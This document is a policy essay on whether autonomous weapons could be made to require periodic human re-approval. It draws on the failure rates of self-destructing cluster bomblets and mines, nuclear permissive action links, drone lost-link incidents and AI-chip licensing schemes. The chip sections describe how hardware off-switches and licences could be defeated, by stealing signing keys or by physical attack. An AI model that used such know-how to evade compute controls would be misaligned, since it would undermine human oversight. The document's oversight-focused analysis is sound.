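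Clearance teams reported only sites where they had found unexploded bomblets, so the study excluded shells that left none, which inflates the average. This probably does not explain the whole gap. At the test rate, a shell of 49 bomblets leaves an average of about half a dud. If the bomblets fail independently, the chance that a shell leaves six or more, as one did at site 601 Alpha, is less than one in 50,000. Anecdotal evidence from Iraq also suggests a high rate. British commanders there assumed in 2003 that 0.74% of their M85s would fail, but a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%.

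The M85 still failed less often than the older American bomblets used in Lebanon, which had no self-destruct mechanism. The UN-backed coordination centre there thought 25% was a realistic failure rate for all types of bomblet combined. King and colleagues could not determine how much of the difference came from the self-destruct mechanism and how much from the M85's newer design and better manufacture.

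### Why the tests were too optimistic

The Norwegian test hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. The M85 normally explodes when it hits the ground. If it doesn't, a slow-burning delay should set it off some seconds later. On hard gravel the impact nearly always worked, so only 26 of the 9,304 explosions came from the delay. In another nine cases the bomblet had armed but the delay failed. The self-destruct mechanism therefore failed in nine of the 35 cases where it was needed, or about a quarter.

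Thirty-five trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to two in five. Even one in eight is far above 1%. Without the mechanism, 1.38% of the bomblets would have failed instead of 1.11%, so most of the M85's good test result came from its ordinary fuze.

The remaining 95 duds had never fully armed, and the self-destruct mechanism cannot work until the bomblet arms. The mechanism also uses the same detonator as the impact fuze. One damaged part can therefore disable both the impact fuze and its back-up. Many of the duds the researchers examined had visible damage of this kind, from scraping against a neighbouring bomblet as they left the shell or from fragments of another one exploding nearby. A single fault could likewise disable both the targeting software and the shutdown timer of an autonomous weapon if they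 share a processor or power supply.

Battle conditions cause further failures. Mud, snow and branches cushion the impact, so more bomblets depend on the self-destruct mechanism. Tired gun crews set fuzes wrongly, and old stocks corrode. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster and damages more bomblets. With the strongest charge available to the Norwegian guns, the failure rate rose to 1.47%, and some other armies have longer guns that can fire an even stronger charge.

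But not all of this applied in Lebanon, where the ground was mostly hard, the ammunition was in good condition and the Israeli crews were under little pressure. King and colleagues consider these conditions favourable and expect worse results elsewhere. Nobody repeated the Norwegian test while changing one condition at a time, so the study cannot show how much of the tenfold gap came from the firing charge, damage in flight or something else. It does show that a good result on a test range can be a poor predictor of performance in war.

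The measured failure rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined. Some sources credited the M85 with a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which excludes duds that had not armed. Excluding them lowers the Norwegian result from 1.11% to about 0.1%. The study rejects the distinction because rough handling can arm an unarmed dud and then set it off. Negotiators who set a maximum rate of failed shutdowns for autonomous weapons will likewise have to define a shutdown, including whether a drone that has stopped attacking but still carries a live warhead has shut down.

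Governments that stocked the M85 responded to some of these points. Switzerland, for instance, said technical changes set its version apart from the Israeli one. According to the study, small changes of this kind cannot affect most of the causes of failure. Norway announced in 2004 that it would accept no more than 1% duds, whatever the weather or terrain. It later suspended use of its own M85s and argued against exempting bomblets just because they could self-destruct.

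Even a low failure rate can leave many unexploded weapons behind. Israeli media reports suggest that about four million bomblets of all types fell on southern Lebanon in 2006. A failure rate of 1% would have left 40,000 of them unexploded. Soldiers may also trust a low rate too much. Human Rights Watch, which King and colleagues cite, thought the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85.

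### Self-destructing mines in the Gulf War

American mines had a backup that the M85 lacked. Their self-destruct timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if the timer failed, the battery was supposed to run out within 120 days. The Pentagon put the timer's reliability at 99.99% and the battery backup's above 99.999%. Its mine office had tested almost 67,000 mines over 14 years and reported that none were live at the end.

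GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compares these claims with what happened in Kuwait. US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 war. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to destroy themselves. CMS, an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of the country's seven sectors, recorded 1,977 that had failed.

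The Department of Defense called CMS's data unreliable, and it had good evidence in one case. The company listed 746 duds of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although US forces said they had fired only 432. Either the company misidentified some of what it found or the military's records were incomplete, and nobody has established which.

The main finding holds even without those mines. Nearly all the mines used in the war were air-dropped Gators, and CMS recorded 1,046 Gator duds in a single sector. Those duds alone are 0.9% of the 116,770 Gators used, about ninety times the claimed rate of 0.01%. The figure would fall to the claimed rate only if CMS had misidentified almost all of them. The Pentagon's manager for mines visited the clearance operation and thought the recording was thorough and accurate. The exact rate is unknown, partly because the services may have used more mines than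 they reported, but it was almost certainly far above 0.01%.

Military documents also gave higher figures. According to a 1998 Army field manual, 2% to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct as intended. A July 2000 Army study gave dud rates above 7% and 10% for two versions of the artillery-fired anti-tank mine.

The Gator results might still have complied with the 1996 protocol. The protocol's 10% allowance at 30 days is a thousand times the failure rate the Pentagon claimed, and well above 0.9%. Even the full 1,977 duds are less than 2% of the mines used. If each of the other six sectors had held as many, the total would have been nearly 12%, but GAO had no figures for them. Compliance with the 120-day limit is harder to judge, because the clearance workers did not test how many duds would still have worked as mines. They treated them as dangerous, and some thought they had seen Gators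 explode on their own more than a year after the war, possibly because of the heat.

These mines also show the trade-off between failed and unintended shutdowns. According to the field manual, a mine destroys itself between 80% and 100% of the way through its set time, so mines set for four hours start destroying themselves after 3 hours and 12 minutes. About 0.5% of mines fail an electronic self-test and blow up immediately. The designers accepted some early shutdowns in order to have fewer late ones. In one test of 564 Volcano mines, which are another type, 66 failed, including six that detonated early and one that detonated late.

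A timer is also of limited use to people who do not know when it started. According to one Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and units then ended up manoeuvring through the minefields. Bomb-disposal teams did not rely on the timers even when they knew the settings. Their procedure was to wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest setting, and then blow up the remaining mines from a distance.

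The Pentagon rightly pointed out that no American casualty was recorded as caused by an American mine. Mines killed or injured 81 US service members in the war, and the services attributed these casualties to Iraqi mines or mines of unknown type. But the Pentagon gave the auditors no evidence that its mines had caused any enemy losses. Some commanders had been reluctant to use mines where their own troops might later have to pass, which was the problem self-destruction was meant to solve.

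### When many mines fail at once

A failure rate is most informative when weapons fail independently. On 4 August 1972, American pilots flying south of Haiphong in North Vietnam saw more than two dozen US Navy sea mines explode without apparent cause, according to UCAR's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018). *On the little-known consequences of the 4 August 1972 … coronal mass ejecta* (Knipp et al., 2018) describes dozens of mines detonating almost instantaneously during an extreme solar storm, whose ejected material had reached Earth in only 14.6 hours.

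The Navy's investigators suspected that a solar storm had triggered the mines by disturbing the Earth's magnetic field. The Conversation's *Blasts from the past* quotes their declassified report, which found "a high degree of probability" that solar activity was responsible. The mines had detonated with no target present, rather than failing to shut down, and they had detonated together because the same signal reached all of them.

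If 1% of mines fail independently, a field of 1,000 will have about ten failures. If there is instead a 1% chance of an event that makes every mine fail, the average is the same, but the field will usually have no failures and occasionally have 1,000. Testing weapons one at a time in ordinary conditions cannot reveal this second kind of risk. Autonomous weapons that run the same software would be exposed to it, and a failure rate written into a treaty would not distinguish it from the risk of independent failures.

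### Why two treaty conferences rejected self-destruction as a solution

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines, makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves. During the negotiations, the United States asked for an exception for self-destructing anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines. When the other governments refused, it did not join the treaty. The United States argued that long-lived mines cause most of the harm to civilians, and that mines that destroy themselves within days avoid this harm. It also argued that enemy soldiers can remove anti-tank mines more easily when there are no anti-personnel mines around them.

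The treaty refuses to exempt self-destructing mines because its test is who decides on the explosion. As Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains, it bans mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after looking at who is there. A mine set to self-destruct after fifteen days still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child during that time. The reliability of the timers is also doubtful, but even a perfect timer would not solve this problem.

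The cluster treaty does accept self-destruction as part of an exemption, but only for a few large submunitions that each search for a single object, and self-destruction alone is not enough. Its drafters could believe that a sensor designed to find vehicles would reduce the harm at the moment of attack, whereas an anti-personnel mine has no such sensor. This suggests that a time limit is easier to defend for an autonomous weapon that targets tanks than for one that targets people. The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people is consistent with both treaties.

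States that stayed outside the cluster treaty tried to write a more permissive protocol within the CCW. A United Nations (2010) draft exempted munitions described in a technical annex. The version that reached the CCW's review conference in November 2011 would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed newer ones with a safeguard such as self-destruction. The United States argued that even this would impose rules on the countries with the largest stocks, none of which had joined the 2008 treaty. Many parties to that treaty replied that a second, weaker agreement would legitimise weapons they had just banned. The protocol failed because the conference could not reach consensus.

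Both sides had a point. The M85 results had already undermined the claim that one safeguard was enough, and a protocol based on it would have permitted weapons that failed far more often in combat than in tests. But in the fifteen years since, the countries with the largest stocks have faced no treaty limit specific to cluster munitions. States that want strict rules on autonomous weapons will face the same choice if the CCW offers them only a lenient protocol.

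### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania has since left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the first country to do so. Its September 2024 notice of withdrawal referred to "significant advancements" in the technology and to self-destruct mechanisms that "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published with a new edition of the M85 study, disputes this. The charity acknowledges that new self-destruct mechanisms have appeared since 2008, notably in Russia, but argues that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions. Designers of small bomblets must still trade reliability against effect, and complicated mechanisms make clearance more dangerous.

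Norwegian People's Aid campaigns as well as clearing munitions, and it does not present combat data on the newer designs. Lithuania's argument is weaker, though, because the convention always allowed it to buy weapons with a few large submunitions that each detect a single target and have two electronic ways to disable themselves. A country needs to leave only if it wants weapons that do not meet those conditions, and the evidence that safety mechanisms work is weakest for those weapons. Lithuania's fear of a Russian attack is a more convincing reason for leaving than progress in self-destruct mechanisms.

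The same fear led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave the Ottawa Convention between December 2025 and February 2026. That treaty bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that disable themselves. The United States has also loosened its policy. In December 2025 the Pentagon rescinded the Biden administration's 2022 policy restricting anti-personnel mines to the defence of South Korea. All six countries remain parties to the CCW's mines protocol, which still requires anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or guns to disable themselves, but only to the 1996 standard.

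## How a weapon that needs renewed approval would work

The timer in a self-destructing mine starts when the mine arms, and nobody can extend it. A weapon that needs renewed approval also has a timer, but a human can extend it, only by one authorisation period at a time. If no approval arrives, the weapon stops without needing an order.

### One cycle of approval

Consider a reusable armed drone that patrols ten kilometres of road, with an authorisation period of 30 minutes. One cycle could work like this:

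1. Shortly before noon, the drone generates a long random number that it will never use again. It sends the number to its control station, along with its position and a record of its attacks.
2. An officer looks at the latest images of the road and decides whether the drone may continue.
3. If so, the station writes a permission that names this drone, the stretch of road, tanks as the only type of target, a maximum of two engagements and an expiry time of 12:30. The station adds the drone's random number and signs the message.
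4. The drone checks the signature, its own name and the random number. If anything is wrong, it ignores the message and its old timer keeps running.
5. If everything matches, the timer resets to 12:30 and the engagement counter resets to two.
6. If no valid permission has arrived by 12:30, the timer cuts off the drone's ability to attack and the drone enters its safe state, such as flying home.

The digital signature in step 3 is a number that the station computes from the message and a secret key. The drone holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If an enemy intercepts the permission and changes "tanks" to "vehicles", the signature no longer matches. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses the same method to lock computer chips, and notes that it leaves no secret on the device for an attacker to extract. Someone who took a captured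 drone apart would therefore find nothing they could use to approve another drone.

The random number prevents an enemy from reusing a recorded approval. Without it, a thief who recorded the noon approval might keep a stolen drone armed all afternoon. Petrie's chips would use numbers 128 binary digits long. Even after 36 trillion approvals, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about one in ten trillion trillion.

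A simpler method is to number the permissions in order and have the drone reject any whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. The drone could then stay silent, which matters because radio signals can reveal its position. But an enemy could block permission number seven at noon, record it and deliver it at two o'clock, when it would still look new. The drone could reject it only by comparing the permission's expiry time with a clock that the enemy had not altered.

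The timer must not depend on the targeting software, or one fault could disable both, as with the M85's shared detonator. A drone's timer would need its own clock and power supply, and a direct connection to the firing circuit. The design is also safer if that circuit works only while it has a current permission, rather than until a signal switches it off, because a dead timer then stops the weapon. Petrie's chips follow this principle by starting with no permission whenever they power on. A drone designed this way would lose its permission if its power failed in flight, even for a moment.

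Each renewal must also replace the time remaining, not add to it. Suppose the station sends an approval every ten minutes, four out of five get through, and each adds 30 minutes. After six hours the drone would have almost nine hours of unused permission, so it could go that long without a new approval, instead of 30 minutes at most.

Finally, the approval has to come from a person. A weapon that merely deactivates when it loses its connection, like the small systems China mentioned in Geneva, checks only that the radio works, and a station could keep sending the signal with nobody in the room.

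### Approval by mission, period, area or attack

The permission in the example combines limits on time, area, targets and attacks. A treaty could require any one of these limits on its own, but only one of the variants below is periodic re-authorisation.

| Variant | What ends the permission | Is it periodic re-authorisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Per mission | The end of the mission | No |
| Per period | A timer, unless a human renews the permission | Yes |
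| Per area | Leaving the approved area | No |
| Per engagement | Using up the approved attacks | No |
| Fixed period loaded before launch | A timer that nobody can extend | No |

Approval per mission depends least on the radio link. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", instructions that people set out before deploying the weapon, and argues that command can preserve responsibility without constant direct control. This may be reasonable for a twenty-minute mission, but for a week-long patrol it leaves the problem Norway raised in Geneva, that a single decision before launch cannot account for later changes.

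Approval per engagement has two versions. In one, a person approves each target. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed that the operator and commander each carry a physical key containing an identity code, and that the weapon should not work without these codes. A person would have to select every target, so the weapon would no longer be autonomous. They allowed a narrow exception for defence against incoming missiles and shells, where the system would wait for a human decision for as long as it safely could.

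The other version, which Norway suggested, caps how many attacks a weapon may make between approvals. The weapon still chooses its targets, so it remains autonomous. The cap limits the number of mistakes but not how old the human's information is, since a drone approved for two attacks might make one on Monday and the other on Thursday.

A limit on area has a similar gap. A ground robot guarding a bridge may never leave its approved area, so it would never need a new approval. The weapon must also know where it is, and an enemy can fake satellite navigation signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer engineer at the University of Chester, describes a method that is harder to fool. A chip exchanges coded messages with servers at known locations, and the delay shows the greatest distance it could be from each, because no signal travels faster than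 light. Some researchers propose disabling chips that cannot verify their location this way. A weapon could use this method only while it had a link to such servers.

The fixed period needs no radio, so jamming cannot interrupt it. For a loitering munition that can fly for only forty minutes, it may be nearly as good as re-authorisation, since there is little time to renew approval. Re-authorisation is most useful for weapons that can keep operating for hours or months, such as reusable drones, armed ground robots and uncrewed ships. For these weapons, a fixed period would be either too short for the mission or so long that the original decision would be out of date before it ended.

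Periodic renewal can work without radio. A drone that returns to base every three hours could receive its next permission through a cable. But its authorisation period would have to cover the whole flight, and nobody could shorten it while the drone was away.

The American directive described earlier, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require periodic renewal of approval, because a drone that stays within its intended time and area never has to obtain further operator input. According to CNAS, the 2012 version limited only time, while the 2023 version added area but softened the required assurance from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence". The directive may change again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

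### How long a weapon can act after consent ends

An officer who wants to stop the drone can send a stop command if the radio works. The authorisation period matters when that command cannot get through.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, addressed a similar problem with computers that keep their own copies of a shared file. A *lease* lets a computer rely on its copy for a limited time, such as ten seconds. If someone wants to change the file, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. It does not need a reply, because a computer may not rely on its copy after its lease expires.

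The same reasoning limits how long a weapon can keep operating after its last approval. Call the authorisation period *T* and the largest possible error in the weapon's clock *e*. If an officer gives the last approval at noon, the weapon must stop by noon plus *T* + *e*. An officer who withdraws consent later waits at most *T* + *e*, and the wait is longest if they do so immediately after the approval. With a 30-minute period and an approval every ten minutes, the wait would be between 20 and 30 minutes, ignoring clock error, if the last approval reached the weapon, and less if it did not.

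Gray and Cheriton also had the leaseholder shorten its lease by the message's travel time plus an allowance for clock error. If a drone with a 30-minute lease did this with a five-second delay and a ten-second allowance, it would stop after 29 minutes and 45 seconds. Its crew could be confident that it had stopped by the 30-minute mark.

The time limit on each approval works only if the clock's error has a known maximum. A clock that runs 1% slow would add only 18 seconds to a 30-minute period, but a clock that stops could extend the period indefinitely. A second timer, or a physical limit such as fuel, would guard against that.

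Each approval period must also start when the officer makes the decision. Suppose the officer approves at noon, but the station cannot get the approval to the drone until 12:20. If the drone starts a new 30-minute period then, it will operate until 12:50, 50 minutes after the decision.

Even a perfect timer only limits what happens after someone withdraws approval. It does not stop a drone that is attacking the wrong vehicles if an officer keeps renewing approval because nobody has noticed the mistake.

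### How lost messages stop a weapon

A shorter permission period limits the harm from a weapon that nobody can reach, but it also gives the crew fewer chances to renew before the weapon stops. Suppose the drone receives its first permission at launch, and the station tries to send a new one every ten minutes for six hours. Each try independently has an 80% chance of success. If each permission lasts 30 minutes, three tries in a row must fail before the drone stops. The chance of three particular tries failing is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, but the chance of three failures in a row at some point in the mission is higher because the run could start at many different tries.

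The table shows the chance of at least one unintended shutdown during the mission. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that the drone can strike once every ten minutes.

| Authorisation period | Failed tries in a row needed to stop the drone | Chance of an unintended shutdown | Possible strikes in one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 2 | 71% | about 2 |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 20% | about 3 |
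| 40 minutes | 4 | 4% | about 4 |
| 60 minutes | 6 | 0.2% | about 6 |

Doubling the approval period from 30 to 60 minutes doubles the number of strikes an unreachable drone could carry out, but makes an unintended shutdown over a hundred times less likely. This suggests that a moderately long period may work better than a very short one if a strict limit on engagements caps the number of strikes regardless of the period's length.

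Trying to renew approval more often also helps. Trying every five minutes allows six tries in a 30-minute period and cuts the chance of an unintended shutdown from 20% to about 0.3%. A weapon that nobody can reach still stops just as soon, because the period is the same length. But the crew would have more radio traffic and, if each try needs a new human decision, more interruptions.

The chance of an unintended shutdown can depend heavily on small differences in timing. The calculation assumes that the third try arrives just before the 30 minutes end. If it arrives one second late, two failures in a row are enough to stop the drone, and the chance rises to about 70%. A treaty that set the approval period without regard to how often crews can renew approval could therefore produce very different results in two armies.

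The weakest assumption is that failures are independent. Hills, broken antennas and jamming tend to block several messages in a row. If the link works perfectly except for one 72-minute blackout mid-mission, it is still available 80% of the time, but the drone will certainly stop, whether the approval period is 30 or 60 minutes. The 0.2% figure is therefore much too optimistic for a battlefield where failures cluster, and an army would need to know how long its blackouts last as well as how many messages it loses.

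In a test using data from a working computer system, Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep files consistent by 90% compared with using no leases, and that longer leases added little benefit. Weapons would need much longer periods, because a computer can renew an expired lease with only a short delay, but a drone whose permission has expired may already have landed in a field.

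### Permissive action links on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have had coded locks, called permissive action links, since the 1960s. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines them as devices that prevent arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. According to Sandia's *Always/Never*, a documentary by the American laboratory that developed the locks, the Eisenhower administration had shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies, and the Kennedy administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use them without the president's consent. With the locks, a foreign pilot could carry an American bomb without having the code to arm it.

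These locks show that one person can hold a weapon while someone else controls permission to use it. They also have to satisfy the "always/never" rule, which requires a nuclear weapon to always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. A weapon that needs renewed approval would break the "always" half if it shut down unintentionally, and the "never" half if it failed to shut down when it should.

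The United States sets separate requirements for each half. The Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. For "always", the military measures the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out, according to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). A standard for autonomous weapons could also set one limit for failed shutdowns and another for unintended ones.

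Designers cannot run a billion tests to confirm a one-in-a-billion risk, so they rely on independent barriers. If each of two barriers fails once in a thousand accidents and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in one accident in a million. American warheads therefore have two separate switches that keep electrical energy away from the parts needed for detonation. One lets energy through only after receiving a signal that indicates human intent. The weapon cannot store that signal, so a person has to enter it. The other lets energy through when sensors detect the expected flight path. These switches mainly prevent accidents, whereas the permissive action link prevents unauthorised people from using the weapon.

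An autonomous weapon could borrow both ideas. Its software should not be able to generate its own approval, and the device that checks approvals should share as few parts as possible with the device that counts time. Designers should also decide in advance which part breaks first. American warheads contain "weak links", components that are necessary for detonation but fail at relatively low levels of heat or force, so a fire should ruin them before it damages the safety barriers.

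Unlike a weapon that needs renewed approval, a permissive action link needs the right code only once, and its official definition includes no expiry. Some types can be relocked, but the crew has to do it. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, argues that American safeguards concentrate on the time before the president authorises an attack, and that the danger of unauthorised launches grows after a first limited strike. A permissive action link is therefore closer to approval per mission than to re-authorisation, and its record is little evidence of whether a weapon can stay in contact well enough to receive a new code every half hour.

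The US Navy's experience suggests that renewing a weapon's approval would be difficult. The Navy long went without coded locks on its submarine missiles, partly because messages may not reach a submerged submarine. Crews now need a code from outside the submarine to launch, but they need it only once.

The number of weapons also matters. Guards, inspections and a rule that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon all help protect its lock. An army with hundreds of thousands of cheap drones could not protect each one this way.

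### AI chips that stop without a licence

Research on AI chips comes closer to periodic renewal. Some researchers worry that developers could use large numbers of advanced chips to train dangerous AI systems, or that smugglers could take the chips to countries barred from buying them. They propose *offline licensing*, in which a chip does a limited amount of work and then needs a new licence from a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licences as temporary passwords. When one expires, the chip would shut down or run at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that people could deliver the licences by hand, so the system would work even for chips with no network connection.

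Petrie's design is the most detailed. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling an essential function such as addition. A block generates a one-time number, receives a signed licence and adds to its usage allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and when it reaches zero the block stops that function. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. A missing drone would be hard to switch off remotely for the same reasons.

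Petrie's allowance limits work instead of time, so it is more like a cap on engagements than an authorisation period. An idle chip could keep its unused allowance for months. That would be unacceptable for a weapon, because the situation on the road changes whether or not the drone is firing. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a licence with both a work budget and an expiry date, which is closer to what a weapon would need.

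It also identifies whoever holds the signing key as the real authority. For weapons, this would matter most in exports. A seller that kept the key could ground the buyer's drones during a war by refusing to renew their approval, but would lose that control if it gave the buyer the key. The United States kept the codes to the nuclear weapons it shared with its allies, but countries may refuse that arrangement for ordinary drones. Ansari similarly concludes that the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political rather than technical.

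Keys create military risks too. Petrie warns that a thief with a signing key could issue unlimited licences, and that destroying every copy of the key could permanently disable the chips. If one headquarters held every copy, a strike on it might therefore stop a whole fleet of drones when their current permissions ran out. Keeping copies elsewhere reduces this danger but creates more places to steal a key from. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches and requiring several people to sign together. Joint signing makes theft harder, but one missing officer could delay a renewal.

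Using thousands of blocks makes a chip much harder to unlock, because an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging anything else. But adding blocks can also increase unintended shutdowns. If a weapon worked only when ten blocks were all unlocked, and each wrongly stayed locked once in a thousand missions, about 1% of missions would fail for that reason alone.

Several of Petrie's solutions do not transfer well to weapons. A licence that lasts for days would let a data centre keep running through a network failure, but a drone with several days' permission would hardly be under renewed control. Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, so it matters little if an attacker unlocks a few. With weapons, a militia that unlocks a single armed drone can kill people with it. Ansari describes a scheme that slows chips to 1% of their normal speed when their licences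 run out, but there is no sensible equivalent for a warhead.

### Which parts exist

Signatures, random-number generators and timers are ordinary components, and leases are an established idea in computing. Ansari compares licensed chips to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features when customers pay for them. Petrie (2024) estimated in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a software update could add a basic licensing system within a year to existing AI chips that already had certain common security features. That version would still be vulnerable to physical attack, which would be a more serious weakness in weapons that an enemy captures.

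The stronger versions are further from being ready. Ansari rates off-switches built into chips as needing research and development, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari cites an earlier estimate that full on-chip controls would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A weapon needs a much simpler circuit than an AI chip does, so its controls could probably be ready sooner. But weapons may sit in depots for decades, and a signature method fixed in the hardware could become breakable in that time. Petrie recommends including several methods, some resistant to quantum computers.

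For autonomous weapons, the complete cycle so far exists mostly in proposals. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) sketched rules for a weapon that would continuously process coded keys while it attacked a target, disarm itself if civilians captured it, and destroy itself if enemy forces did. There seems to be no published test in which a conventional weapon repeatedly received human approval, lost contact and then shut down under realistic battle conditions.

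Faults in a renewal system could go unnoticed, as they did with the M85's self-destruct mechanism in the Norwegian trials, because ordinary missions would rarely trigger a shutdown. With the 60-minute period in the example, 1,000 six-hour missions would produce only about two shutdowns on average. Testers would have to withhold approval deliberately, many times and in bad conditions, to find out how often the drone stops.

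## What happens when approval lapses

When a drone's permission runs out, its timer can cut off the firing circuit, but the drone is still in the air with explosives on board. Whatever safe state it then enters puts someone at risk, whether the people below, the soldiers it was defending or whoever finds it afterwards.

### Choosing a safe state

A loitering munition cannot stop in midair when its approval lapses. If it disarms and continues on its course, it flies until its battery is empty and then falls on whatever is below. The wreck is still dangerous, because disarming cuts the firing circuit but leaves the explosive in place. Circling gives the crew time to restore contact, but if they can't, the munition still falls when its battery runs out. Flying home moves the danger to the crew, who have to recover an aircraft full of explosive, and the munition must turn back while it has enough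 battery for the trip. Landing in a field is safer for people below but leaves an intact weapon that a child or enemy soldier could find. Self-destruction leaves the least to find, but over a road full of refugees it could hurt people much as an attack would.

The least bad choice is probably for the munition to fly to empty ground that the crew picked before launch and self-destruct there. It needs an accurate position to do that, and the jamming that blocked the approval signal may also have blocked satellite navigation.

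An armed ground vehicle is an easier case because it can halt and lock its gun. Halting still exposes any soldiers who were relying on it for cover, and an enemy may tow it away with its ammunition. Driving home without supervision could be worse, since people and cars may be in the way. Self-destruction endangers anyone beside the vehicle, often its own infantry.

Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an armed underwater vehicle might lose contact on every mission, and its designers can't treat lapsed approval as a rare emergency. If the vehicle sinks itself in deep water, it endangers almost nobody, but in shallow water a trawler may catch the explosive in its net. If it surfaces, its owner can find it and renew its approval, but a ship might hit it or another navy might pick it up. Returning to harbour brings a warhead close to moored ships and dock workers, and self-destructing endangers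 any vessel nearby.

If a ship's defensive gun shuts down, the crew are most at risk, because the gun shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. The gun is bolted to the deck, so it cannot return, land or sink, and blowing it up would injure the sailors it protects. A more sensible safe state would be for the gun to keep tracking targets but fire on each one only when a sailor approved it. That may be too slow against a missile seconds away, so the crew would need a warning well before the permission ended. An enemy cannot jam the short cable between the crew and the gun, so a lapse would usually mean that somebody had forgotten, was hurt or had decided not to renew. If the gun fails to shut down, it endangers other people, such as the crew of a friendly helicopter approaching the ship.

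Designers must also decide whether a weapon can resume attacking after entering its safe state. If a drone circles and waits for a new approval, little is lost when the shutdown was a mistake. But anyone who can forge or steal an approval can also reactivate the drone, which would be impossible if it had self-destructed. A design could combine these approaches by having the drone stop attacking at 12:30, circle for ten minutes in case a new approval arrives, and then either self-destruct or fly home without accepting further approvals.

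No single safe state suits all four weapons, so a treaty that required self-destruction in every case would be wrong for the ship's gun and often wrong for the ground vehicle. US test ranges have long dealt with similar variety, and can require a rocket, missile or drone to carry a *flight termination system*, which ends the flight if the vehicle strays. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets common rules for these systems, and SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies them with minor changes at a Swedish launch site.

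The American standard mostly specifies a result. The falling vehicle must not endanger any protected area, and any engine that could carry it into one must stop. Designers may achieve this by shutting off fuel, opening a parachute, breaking the vehicle up or turning its control surfaces so that it cannot glide. A treaty could take the same approach, but a battlefield commander usually cannot clear people from the area where a vehicle might fall, as a range can.

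### Aircraft that lost their control link

Uncrewed aircraft already need a safe state for when they lose contact with their operators, and this often goes wrong. More than 400 large US military drones crashed in major accidents after 2001, according to a Washington Post investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014). None of these accidents had killed anyone, though some came close. The version in the Daily Herald adds that control links were disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the worst crashes.

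Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, attributes a lower share of crashes to lost links. It lists 142 crashes of military drones from January 2009 to mid-November 2013 and attributes 16 of them, or 11%, to a lost link. But it gives at most one cause per crash and often none, while the Post counted every crash in which a link failed. Neither figure is the chance that a lost link ends in a crash, and most drones that lose contact just circle until their operators restore it.

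On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Its software should have returned it to base, according to FlightGlobal (2010). Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed it. The Navy found a software anomaly, restricted how the helicopters could fly and developed a fix.

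The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives the probable cause. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and it abandoned the routine. A weapon could fail in the same way if a new permission arrived just as the old one expired. One defence would be to make the weapon finish entering its safe state before it processes any new message. The Fire Scout fleet had logged more than 1,000 hours since December 2006, but ordinary flying is unlikely to expose a fault that depends on such exact timing.

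On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force shot down an armed Reaper drone that had been on a combat mission over Afghanistan. Its controllers in the United States had lost contact with it, and it was flying towards Tajikistan. An F-15E fighter fired a missile that disabled its engine. The controllers regained the link at the last minute and steered it into a remote mountainside, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), which summarises a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* describes it as the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone.

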